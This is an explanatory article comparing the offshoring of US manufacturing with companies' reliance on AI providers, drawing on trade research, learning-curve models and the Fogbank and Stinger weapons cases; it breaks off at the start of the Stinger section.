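# Offshoring of US Manufacturing as a Precedent for Dependence on AI Providers

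## What is the comparison between offshoring and reliance on AI providers?

In the second half of the twentieth century, American companies began moving much of their manufacturing to other countries, mostly because production cost less there. In 2026, some business leaders and software engineers began comparing reliance on AI to this offshoring. Companies can now buy some of the work their own staff used to do, such as writing software, checking claims or drafting reports, cheaply and immediately from a few AI companies. In the view of those making the comparison, these buyers are repeating the history of American industry by turning to a cheap outside supplier and letting their own abilities lapse. They then find the supplier hard to replace, and eventually someone uses that dependence against them.

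Two essays make this comparison most fully. Denis Stetskov, who runs software engineering teams in Ukraine, published *The West Forgot How to Make Things* in April 2026, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable" in June. Both start from industrial decline. Nadella fears that a few AI companies will end up selling what every other company knows, while Stetskov fears that in ten years too few people will have that knowledge.

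### Terms

Offshoring means moving production to another country, whether the work stays inside the same firm or goes to a foreign supplier. Outsourcing means paying another firm, at home or abroad, to do work once done in-house. An American carmaker that shifts an assembly line to its own plant in Mexico has offshored the work without outsourcing it. A hospital that closes its laundry and hires a company across town has outsourced the work without offshoring it. Writers on AI often use the words interchangeably, and Nadella writes "outsourcing" when the history he has in mind is largely offshoring. The difference matters for AI because an American bank that hands document review to an American AI company has only outsourced it, while a French bank that signs the same contract has also put the work within reach of a foreign government.

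An AI provider is a company that develops AI models and sells access to them, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or its rival Anthropic. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, was a frontier model in the summer of 2026.

Business customers mostly reach frontier models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model run by someone else. An insurer's program might send the text of a claim to the provider's computers and receive a summary a few seconds later. The insurer pays by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, and never has a copy of the model. The provider may also keep records of these exchanges. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) gives the example of a federal judge in New York who ordered OpenAI in January 2026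 to hand over twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because it stored the conversations on its own servers.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion of them, according to the newsletter *Welcome to June 28, 2026* (2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, as the American company Thinking Machines Lab did with its first model, Inkling. Nolan (2026) reported in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that Thinking Machines Lab itself does not place Inkling at the top of the benchmarks, and that the most advanced open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using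 it if the developer raises prices, changes its terms or goes bankrupt. The firm still needs chips, electricity and people who know how to run the model.

### Nadella's essay

Nadella posted his essay on X and on his own site on 14 June 2026. It drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. The blog post *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces most of the text.

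Nadella thinks AI models are new in their ability to absorb the expertise of people and organizations and turn it into a commodity that any competitor can buy. He concludes that a firm needs both human capital, which is the knowledge, judgment and relationships of its people, and token capital, which is the AI capability it builds and owns. He expects human capital to become more valuable as token capital grows, because people set the goals and spot the patterns that matter.

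A "learning loop" joins the two. Staff use AI in their work, the firm records what succeeded and what they had to correct, and it uses that record to improve its own system. According to Nadella, the firm needs private evaluations, which test whether a model is getting better at outcomes the business cares about, private training environments, where a model improves on records of the firm's real work, and a knowledge base that staff and software can search. His test of whether a company controls its own AI is whether it can replace the general-purpose model underneath and keep the expertise of the "company veteran" it has built on top.

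The comparison with manufacturing takes up only a few sentences near the end. In the first phase of globalization, he writes, "entire industrial economies were hollowed out by outsourcing". GDP figures looked fine, but the displacement was real and people still feel the consequences. He does not want AI to repeat this, with "a small number of AI systems capturing all the economic returns", and he predicts that voters and governments would not tolerate it. He offers the comparison as a warning, without figures or examples from particular industries. The danger he describes is that a firm's knowledge leaks out and loses its market value, not that workers will get worse at their jobs.

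A month later, in a July post that Nolan quotes, Nadella explained how the leak would happen. He wrote that companies pay for AI twice, once in money for tokens and again in the know-how they reveal while making the models useful. He says models learn from the "exhaust" of use: the prompts people write, the tools that AI agents call, and above all the corrections people make when the model is wrong. This is plausible, but it depends on whether a provider has the right to train on what a customer sends and wants to do so. Nolan's report includes no example of a provider using a customer's corrections to compete with that customer. *Microsoft's Nadella Doubles Down* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Nadella warned more bluntly on CNN later that month about companies that "outsource thinking" to AI labs.

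Other executives have made similar complaints. Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, said on CNBC in July that the leading labs extract their customers' data and processes while charging premium prices. David Sacks, the former White House AI and cryptocurrency adviser, agreed with Karp and called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly.

Both chief executives have a commercial interest in their advice. Palantir's software lets a company use any model without exposing its data, and Microsoft sells the cloud services in which a company would build its learning loop. Waters (2026) called one line of the June essay "a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred future", and Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, noted that Microsoft had announced its own AI models the week before. Javaid Sofi, replying to Nadella on the University of Chicago site ProMarket,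 accepts most of the advice but objects that it moves the dependence from the model to the cloud. However, Microsoft also owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, so Nadella is arguing against the pricing power of a company in which his own shareholders have a large stake.

Nadella (2026), *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, describes a system for processing trade claims that Unilever, the consumer-goods company, built with a Microsoft team. Unilever used a frontier model to collect claims data and build a benchmark, then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on that benchmark at a fraction of the cost. It also kept control of the intellectual property. Nadella adds that for much everyday office work, a better model no longer improves the result by much. He gives no numbers for the Unilever case, and Unilever is his company's customer. If his account is right, at least some buyers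 can start with a frontier provider and then leave it.

### Stetskov's essay

Stetskov's essay drew attention from programmers. After milkglass posted *The West forgot how to make things* on the discussion site Hacker News, the thread passed 1,000 points and 700 comments within sixteen hours.

He finds a recurring pattern in arms production. A country builds up a capability over decades, finds a cheaper substitute, lets "the human pipeline atrophy", enjoys the savings, and discovers the loss when a crisis comes. One of his cases is the European Union's promise in March 2023 to supply Ukraine with a million artillery shells within twelve months. European plants could then make 230,000 a year, and the EU delivered about half of the promised shells by the deadline. France had stopped making propellant in 2007. He also cites the Stinger missile, whose makers had to call back engineers in their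 seventies, and Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that the United States struggled to make again.

From such cases he estimates that restoring production takes three to five years for a simple weapon and five to ten for a complex one. He compares this with the time it takes to train a programmer, who needs three to five years to become competent, five to eight to become senior, and ten or more to reach the top technical grades. If companies stop hiring beginners because AI does beginners' work, they save money immediately. The shortage appears five to ten years later, as the senior engineers retire, and companies then cannot train replacements quickly, whatever their budget. The argument depends on this delay, because the firm's accounts would not show the problem for most of that time.

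The military precedent fits less well than he suggests. Few of his cases involve offshoring. Most are production lines that closed or companies that merged at home, after the Pentagon told contractors in 1993 to consolidate. Stinger production did not move abroad, and the "cheaper substitute" was to buy fewer weapons after the Cold War. He also says the constraint was knowledge and never money, but by his own account the Stinger's electronics were obsolete, one of its components was out of production, and Europe had a single major producer of TNT, so machines and materials were missing as well as people. Programmers who use AI still read, test and correct code every day, so any loss of skill should be slower and more uneven than when a missile line shuts down completely.

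Stetskov allows that none of this may matter. "Maybe AI gets good enough, and the bet pays off", he writes, and he declines to predict what models will do in 2031. If AI can eventually do what senior engineers do, a shortage of senior engineers is no disaster, provided the AI stays available. Within days, a commenter on HaraldvonBlauzahn's post *The West Forgot How to Build. Now It's Forgetting Code* pointed out that even reliable AI would probably belong to a few companies, and asked what would happen if they cut people off. Another replied, "Open source models?" Stetskov took up the issue later, in an October essay in his newsletter, *From the Trenches*, about how long it takes to leave a vendor and who sets the deadline.

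### Three claims that people run together

In conversation, people usually reduce the comparison to one idea, that handing work to someone else means losing the money, the skill and the control. These are three separate claims, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

Nadella's main worry is that the supplier will keep the profits, which could happen even if the buyer lost no know-how. Manufacturing is an awkward precedent for this. Sofi cites figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization for the iPhone 7, which show that Apple kept 42 percent of the price of the phone and workers in China received about 1 percent. Apple left the factory work to others but kept the larger share because it held the design, the software and the brand. The precedent fits factory towns better than shareholders, which may be what Nadella means when he says that the GDP figures looked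 fine.

Stetskov claims that the buyer loses the skill. That loss can happen without an outside supplier, as it did when the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank while no other country was selling it any.

Any buyer that needs access today is vulnerable to having its supply cut off. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Claude Fable 5, and companies that had built on it began to consider using more than one provider. A customer with excellent engineers was as exposed as one with none, and the government that blocked access earned nothing from selling the model.

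Running an open-weight model on its own machines protects a company against being cut off by a provider and probably lowers its bill. Programmers can forget how to write code just as thoroughly when the model runs locally, so the loss of skill needs a different remedy.

Comparing AI with the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, is a different argument because it concerns displaced workers rather than dependence on providers. It belongs with almost 200 economists' warning about job losses, which Nusca (2026) covered in July.

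### The four steps

As an account of cause and effect, the comparison has four steps.

1. Buyers take up a cheap outside supply. Few of an AI provider's customers ever built a model of their own, so what they hand over is the work that the model does: the coding, the summaries, the claims.
2. Capability at home lapses. Experienced people retire, and firms have not trained successors because the outside supply made them look unnecessary.
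3. The supplier becomes hard to replace. Nadella's test applies here. If a company cannot change the model underneath without losing what it has built on top, it has a supplier it cannot leave.
4. Somebody uses the leverage. A provider can raise its prices, change its terms or refuse service, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to stop serving a customer.

None of these steps makes the next one inevitable. According to Nadella, Unilever took up the cheap supply and then moved off it. The steps can also come in a different order. Customers of Fable 5 lost access within days of its launch, long before anyone's skills could have faded. Losing skills makes the damage from a cut-off last longer. A firm whose staff can still do the work by hand gets through it slowly and expensively, while a firm without such staff has to find another supplier or wait years to train people.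 A provider can raise prices only until leaving becomes cheaper than staying, and that limit is much higher for a customer that has forgotten how to do the work.

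## How did American manufacturing move abroad?

The first step of the comparison, in which buyers take up a cheap outside supply, took American manufacturers about forty years. Companies moved one process or product at a time, starting with light assembly, without an overall plan. Meanwhile, foreign competitors took other markets from American firms that had never chosen to leave them. Only the companies' own moves were offshoring, but in both cases the goods ended up coming from abroad, and most research on lost jobs counts the two together.

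### From Hong Kong to the World Trade Organization

In 1963 Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of transistors and early chips, was assembling them in Hong Kong. According to Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), workers there earned about 25 cents an hour, a tenth of the American average. Fairchild made the silicon in California and sent only the manual assembly to Asia. American customs rules encouraged this because a company that assembled American parts abroad paid duty only on the value added there. Rivals soon opened plants in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. Mexico began a similar scheme along its northern border in 1965.

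Some of these companies had already been moving within the United States for decades. Jefferson Cowie's *Capital Moves* (1999) follows the electronics maker RCA from Camden, New Jersey, to Bloomington, Indiana, then briefly to Memphis and finally to Ciudad Juárez in Mexico, each time in search of cheaper labor.

In the 1970s and 1980s, American manufacturers faced competition from Japanese companies selling steel, televisions, cars and then memory chips. The competition in memory chips was an early stage in the long decline of American chipmaking. A strong dollar made Japanese prices harder to match in the early 1980s. In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports, and Honda began building cars in Ohio the following year, so some production moved to the United States.

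The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) reports that American imports from Mexico and Central America rose from $38.5 billion in 1991 to $151.6 billion in 2000, in 2007 dollars. American manufacturing employment still rose by nearly 800,000 between January 1994 and the spring of 1998. However, Hakobyan and McLaren (2016) found that NAFTA sharply slowed wage growth for blue-collar workers in the most exposed industries and places.

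The move to China came with a change in American law that made the existing low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Those rates had applied since 1980, but Congress could withdraw them at an annual review. If it had, the average tariff would have risen from about 4 percent to about 37 percent, a risk that any company considering a supply chain in China had to allow for. In October 2000 the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations, which ended the reviews once China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Imports from China, in 2007 dollars, rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $122 billion in 2000 and $330 billion in 2007. American exports to China were only $57 billion in 2007.

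### Why firms moved

Lower wages were the most obvious reason. Judith Banister estimated in the *Monthly Labor Review* in 2005 that Chinese factory workers cost their employers about 57 cents an hour in 2002, roughly 3 percent of the American figure. Chinese workers also produced less per hour, so the saving per product was much smaller than the wage gap. The saving was largest for goods that need a lot of handwork, and by 2007 China supplied over 40 percent of American imports of luggage, toys and rubber footwear.

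China offered scale as well as low pay, which is why production went there rather than to still poorer countries. More than 150 million people moved from its countryside to its cities, and the government let foreign multinationals operate there and gave its own firms access to foreign machinery and parts that it had long banned. Autor and colleagues report that productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by 8 percent a year between 1998 and 2007, about twice the American rate. Once parts makers had gathered around the assembly plants, a new buyer could find most of its suppliers within a short drive, and each company that arrived made the area more attractive to others.

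Foreign governments paid for part of the move abroad. Taiwan opened a duty-free export zone at Kaohsiung in 1966, Singapore gave tax holidays to foreign electronics firms, and Chinese officials offered cheap land and credit. An American manager comparing two sites saw only the lower price and had little reason to ask who was subsidizing it.

Investors also encouraged this shift. Suzanne Berger and colleagues at MIT argue in *Making in America* (2013) that from the 1980s on, financial markets rewarded companies for selling off their factories and concentrating on design and marketing. A company that owns fewer plants reports a higher return on its assets for the same profit.

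Cheaper shipping and faster communication made it practical to design goods in the United States and manufacture them abroad. Loading loose cargo by hand cost $5.86 a ton in 1956, compared with about 16 cents a ton for the first container ship, according to Marc Levinson's *The Box* (2006). By the 1990s, an engineer in Ohio could send a design file to a factory in Guangdong in minutes.

### Jobs and output

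According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US manufacturing employment peaked in June 1979 and reached its low point in early 2010.

| | Manufacturing jobs | Manufacturing's share of the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1979 | 19.6 million | about 20% (1980) |
| 2000 | 17.3 million | about 15% |
| Early 2010 | 11.5 million | under 12% (2009) |
| November 2026 | about 12.7 million | about 10% (mid-2020s) |

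The output shares for 1980 and 2009 come from the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey's *Monthly Economic Indicators* (2011), and the other two are rounded from national accounts.

US manufacturing employment fell by 12 percent in the 21 years after its peak, according to *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018), and most of that loss came in the recessions of the early 1980s. It then fell by a third in the ten years after 2000. Manufacturing's share of all jobs declined more steadily, from 32 percent in 1948 to 8 percent in 2017, because the rest of the economy kept hiring. Much of the later argument about causes comes from some people looking at the share of jobs and others at the number.

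US manufacturing employment was 12.652 million in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *All Employees, Manufacturing (MANEMP)* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Earnings Summary Table B* (2026) shows a gain of 19,000 jobs in October, and Smith's *November Jobs Report* (2026) gives a gain of 13,000 in November. Together these put employment at about 12.68 million, roughly 100,000 above the low of December 2025. Chinn's *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026) questions how much of this rise is real. The payroll company ADP's series is essentially flat, and the official figures show very little recovery among production workers.

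### Measuring the effect of Chinese imports

National totals cannot show how many of these jobs were lost to trade with China, because much else changed while imports rose and factory jobs fell. Autor and colleagues therefore compared local areas from 1990 to 2007. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which people both live and work.

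They then estimated how exposed each zone was to Chinese competition. If a zone employed 2 percent of the country's toy workers, they assigned it 2 percent of the growth in toy imports from China. They did this for every manufacturing industry, added up the results and divided by the number of workers in the zone. Two zones with the same number of factory workers could have very different exposure, depending on what their factories made.

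Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product. That demand would help domestic factories too, hiding some of the damage from imports. To avoid this problem, "The China Syndrome" predicted each US commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports from the growth of those imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If imports of Chinese furniture were rising in all of them at once, the cause was probably in China.

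"The China Syndrome," a 2013 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2007, a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to these imports lost an additional 4.5 percent of its manufacturing jobs compared with a zone at the 25th percentile. A check using 1970s data showed that the zones later most exposed to Chinese imports were not already losing manufacturing jobs faster than others.

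To get from there to a national figure, they multiplied the effect by the actual rise in imports:

- For 1990–2000, 0.596 × 1.140 (thousand dollars per worker) gives a loss of 0.68 points, against an actual fall of 2.07.
- For 2000–2007, 0.596 × 1.839 gives 1.10 points, against an actual fall of 2.00.

By this estimate, Chinese competition accounts for 44 percent of the decline over the whole period. But some of the import growth came from American demand. When Autor and colleagues counted only the growth that came from China's side, a little under half of the total, the share fell to 21 percent, or 1.53 million workers. Both figures assume that jobs lost in exposed zones did not reappear in others, which a comparison between zones cannot test. Autor and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because the United States was running a large trade deficit, so exports were not creating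 a matching number of jobs.

*The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) estimates the effect of the change in trade law by comparing industries before and after 2000. Permanent normal trade relations with China removed the threat of a tariff increase that would have been large for some industries and small for others. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of threatened increases meant a further loss of about 8 percent of employment. Pierce and Schott found no similar pattern in the European Union, which had not changed its policy toward China. This is good evidence that the law mattered, but it compares industries and does not by itself give a national total.

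Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated that direct competition from China eliminated about 560,000 manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011, a tenth of the sector's losses in those years. Including jobs lost at American suppliers and at local businesses that had served the factories, they put the total for the whole economy at 2.0 to 2.4 million. Estimates of China's share of the manufacturing decline range from a tenth to just over half, depending on the years and the method.

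### Whether places and workers recovered

Autor and colleagues found little movement of workers who lost jobs to imports into growing places or industries up to 2007, contrary to the standard textbook account. The population of areas exposed to import competition hardly changed, unemployment rose, and more people claimed disability benefits. Per resident, federal disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program Congress had set up for people who lose work to imports.

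*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same three economists, found that the exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes nine years after the surge in imports leveled off around 2010.

*Places versus People* (2025) uses records that follow individual workers to distinguish what happened to places from what happened to the people who worked there. The number of jobs in places exposed to import competition more than recovered after 2010. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education and retail, often at low wages, and they went largely to immigrants and to young people who were children when the factories shut. Few former factory workers moved into them. Most stayed in the same area and never fully made up their lost earnings.

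Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2019) draw a less gloomy conclusion from Census Bureau records of individual employers. They agree that Chinese competition cut manufacturing jobs until about 2007, but find that service jobs made up for the losses in well-educated areas such as the West Coast and New England. This did not happen in much of the South and Midwest. Many of the job losses occurred at large multinationals that were adding service jobs at the same time, so a factory closure would not show up in their total headcount.

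### Trade or automation

Automation seems a natural explanation for the loss of manufacturing jobs because factories have produced more with fewer workers. *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector* (Hernandez, 2018), a summary of research for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that manufacturing output was at least 5 percent higher than in 2000. Employment had fallen by more than a quarter, so output per job must have risen by roughly 45 percent.

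*Understanding the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2018), by Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, shows why that inference is weak by separating computers and electronics from the rest of manufacturing. The industry accounts for only about an eighth of manufacturing output but most of its measured growth. When a new processor is twice as fast as the old one and sells at the same price, government statisticians adjust for quality and record a large increase in output, even if the factory shipped the same number of chips. Output in the rest of manufacturing grew slowly before 2000 and barely at all afterwards. Much of the computer industry's production had meanwhile moved to Asia, so its measured growth was weak evidence of the health of American factories.

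Output per worker is also a poor measure of automation. If a company sends its most labor-intensive step to Mexico and keeps the rest, output per remaining American worker rises even though the company hasn't automated anything. In earlier work, Houseman and three colleagues found that the statistics left out much of the saving from switching to cheaper foreign parts, and so overstated growth in manufacturing output by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2007.

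Automation may also have contributed to the job losses. Autor and colleagues found that, among zones with the same import exposure, those with more routine jobs, which computers and machines take over most easily, lost more factory work. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that industrial robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs across the whole economy between 1990 and 2007. The Economic Innovation Group (2024), a research organization in Washington, attributes the state of manufacturing to several interacting shocks and trends, including technology and trade.

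Automation and the shift of spending toward services can explain why manufacturing's share of jobs fell for seventy years. They do not explain well the loss of almost 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, because no new machine arrived in that decade that could have caused it. Two recessions and the surge in imports fit the timing better, but even by the highest estimate above, China accounts for only 1.10 of the 2.00 points lost in 2000–2007, so nearly half of that loss had other causes.

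### The gains

Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager (2019) estimated that when China's share of the American market for a product rose by one percentage point, its consumer price fell by about 1.9 percent, mostly because American producers cut their margins to compete. Prices fell most for the goods that poorer households buy. Jaravel and Sager estimated that consumers gained about $400,000 for each job displaced, far more than a factory worker earned in a year.

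Manufacturers also gained as buyers, since a company that pays less for motors or circuit boards can sell more of what it builds from them. Zhi Wang and colleagues (2018) included this effect and concluded that trade with China had raised total employment and real wages, chiefly through services firms that used Chinese inputs. Acemoglu and colleagues had earlier found no reliable evidence of a similar benefit to industries that buy Chinese goods. The two groups traced inputs through the economy differently, and the question is still open.

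There is less dispute about who gained and who lost. *The China shock*, a later review of the evidence by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, finds that trade benefited consumers but also had substantial adjustment costs, which were most visible where the competing industries had been located. Almost every household saved a little on clothes and electronics, while a few hundred towns lost their main employer. Jaravel and Sager's average is correct for the country as a whole, but it does not reflect the position of a laid-off furniture worker in North Carolina, because the United States never transferred much of the gain to the people who bore the loss.

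### Where economists agree

Few economists dispute that the move was gradual. Even in the worst years, it happened through many small net job losses. From March 1998 to December 2007, manufacturers cut more jobs than they created in 34 of 40 quarters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Wages Annual Averages, 2007*. The largest net loss in a single quarter was 468,000 jobs, out of 3.98 million over the whole period.

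Thousands of firms made these decisions separately, each for its own financial reasons. Christoph Boehm and colleagues (2020) found that American multinationals accounted for 41 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1993 and 2011, more than their share of the workforce, and that their American plants shrank as the parent companies bought more parts abroad. No firm had reason to consider how its departure would affect the suppliers it left behind. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, the number of manufacturing establishments fell by about 65,000 from 2000 to 2010. It fell by nearly 22,000 more by 2018, while employment was growing again.

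Job losses were also uneven across industries. In the 1980s, makers of metal products and machinery cut over 700,000 jobs, while employment in electronics and electrical equipment hardly fell. Between 1990 and 2019, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, electronics and electrical equipment lost more than 1.1 million jobs, over twice the loss in metal products and machinery. Some of the most consequential departures barely show up in job figures because the industries employed so few people. Rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, are one example.

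## How is production know-how lost?

*Restoring American Competitiveness* (Pisano and Shih, 2009) argues that a company that closes a factory and buys the product abroad soon loses the ability to make it, even though it usually keeps the patents, the drawings and the brand. Its suppliers and nearby companies lose part of their own abilities, and eventually the company struggles to design the next product too. Executives told Gary Pisano and Willy Shih, both professors at Harvard Business School, that they could always reverse course if quality slipped or the savings disappeared, but the two professors think the executives were wrong.

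### Tacit knowledge and learning by doing

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have gained through practice and have not fully written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design was in print, but no laboratory built a working laser from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

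Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost as a producer gains experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright showed that each time an aircraft plant doubled its total output, the labor needed per airplane fell by about a fifth. Engineers call this an 80 percent learning curve because each doubling cuts the cost to 80 percent of its previous level. If the tenth unit costs $1,000, the twentieth costs $800 and the fortieth $640.

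How easily a firm loses this advantage depends on where its know-how is held. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a car assembly plant and found that workers were important in discovering improvements, but that most of the resulting knowledge was held in the plant's equipment and procedures. If other factories work the same way, a plant that keeps running can survive a wave of retirements fairly well, but dismantling it would do more harm.

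### A model of learning and forgetting

Economists describe the process with two equations. The first tracks a plant's stock of experience:

E(t) = λE(t−1) + q(t)

E(t) is experience at the end of month t, q(t) is the number of units the plant made that month, and λ (lambda) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the plant forgets nothing and E is simply everything it has ever made. The second equation turns experience into cost:

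c = c₁E^(−b)

Here, c is the cost of a unit, c₁ is the cost when E equals one, and b sets how steeply cost falls. For an 80 percent learning curve, b is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

Suppose a plant on this curve loses 4 percent of its experience each month (λ = 0.96) and then stops production.

- After one year, 0.96^12, or about 61 percent, of its experience remains. Its unit cost on restarting is 0.61^(−0.32) times the old cost, about 17 percent higher.
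- After five years, 0.96^60, or about 9 percent, remains, and a unit costs about 2.2 times as much as before.

After an experienced plant stops production, its cost rises slowly at first because its learning curve is flat, so managers will see little to worry about in the first year. A plant that ran steadily before the stop and restarts at its old rate after five idle years needs about 31 months to bring its cost within 10 percent of the old level.

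The model also implies that a plant needs regular orders just to maintain its experience. If monthly output q is constant, experience levels off at q/(1−λ), which here equals 25 months of output. At that level, the plant loses as much experience each month as it gains.

### How fast do factories forget?

Most of the evidence comes from ships and aircraft. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that 16 American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in four years during the Second World War. Because so many yards built the same ship, researchers can compare the yards month by month.

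In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found that a shipyard's recent output predicted its productivity far better than its total output did, which suggests that older experience had faded. They estimated that yards lost roughly 15 to 25 percent of their experience each month. At the higher rate, a yard would keep only about 3 percent of its experience after a year without production. Yards that started later were more productive at the start than the first ones had been, but once a yard was running it learned little from the others.

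C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built in California. When orders fell in the mid-1970s, the labor needed per plane rose, whereas on an ordinary learning curve it falls as a company builds more planes. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its experience a month, the rate used in the illustration above. He also found that only part of what workers had learned on one version of the plane carried over to the next.

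Later work has lowered these estimates. Peter Thompson went back to the original shipyard records in the National Archives, and his 2001 study showed that investment in equipment explained some of the apparent learning and that yards gained some of their speed at the expense of quality. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson controlled for changes in the mix of ships and concluded that the rate of forgetting was much smaller than earlier researchers had reported and "may well be zero". The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the physicist César Hidalgo as putting Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month, but Thompson is more skeptical in his own summary.

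The table applies the same 80 percent learning curve to each estimate. The costs are illustrations, not figures from the studies.

| Study | Experience lost per month | Left after a year without production | Unit cost after that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, high estimate | 25% | 3% | 3.0 times the old cost |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, low estimate | 15% | 14% | 1.9 times |
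| Benkard | 4% | 61% | 1.17 times |
| Thompson, low estimate | 0% | 100% | unchanged |

Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes work disputing Benkard's result by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had been economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs on the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 rose slightly after strikes and soon returned to normal. Adding parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts to their model explained most of the cost increases that others had attributed to forgetting.

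A strike, however, is a weak test of what a long shutdown does, because it ends within months, and in these cases managers kept the line moving in the meantime. The shipyards were busy throughout the war. None of this research observed a plant that closed for ten years, so the five-year figure in the illustration goes well beyond the data. The model also becomes unrealistic over long intervals. At a 25 percent monthly loss, it puts the unit cost after five years at about 260 times the old one, but a company could start again as a beginner for far less.

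### Fogbank

Two of Stetskov's weapons programs show what a long stop looks like, although production halted at home and did not move offshore.

The Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee had a plant that made Fogbank, a classified warhead material. The plant shut down in the 1990s, and workers dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead. The fullest official account, the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), reports that the NNSA had kept few records of its 1980s process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

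The agency saw the danger and made a plan. It would build a new plant early enough to have two years for relearning the process, practice in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material. It then carried out little of this on time:

- The new plant opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. It was the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in 30 years, so experience of building one had lapsed as well.
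- Work in the pilot plant stopped for a time when the agency moved the money to other warheads.
- The agency dropped the substitute at first, because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute the agency had revived, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby. Popular accounts often give $92 million, which counts the substitute twice.

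The fault turned out to be a missing impurity. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, according to which staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* links to the same article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", and names the impurity as the lesson. Modern cleaning had purified one of the ingredients better than the old method did, and it removed something the material needed. The old method had left the impurity in, but the original workers did not know that it mattered, so they could not have written it down or told a successor about it.

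In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denies the usual account that it lost the recipe. It says such trouble is normal when starting up a complex process from scratch, and that retirements made it worse. In both accounts, the agency had closed the plant and no longer had the staff. GAO also blames management, and says the agency might have avoided the delay if it had followed its own plan. The agency did lose know-how, but with money, time and a few good chemists it was making good Fogbank again by the spring of 2008.

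### Stinger

Raytheon stopped building new Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles in 2002, when the US Army had received all it planned to buy, according to FlightGlobal. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Washington sent Ukraine thousands of Stingers and then had to replace them.

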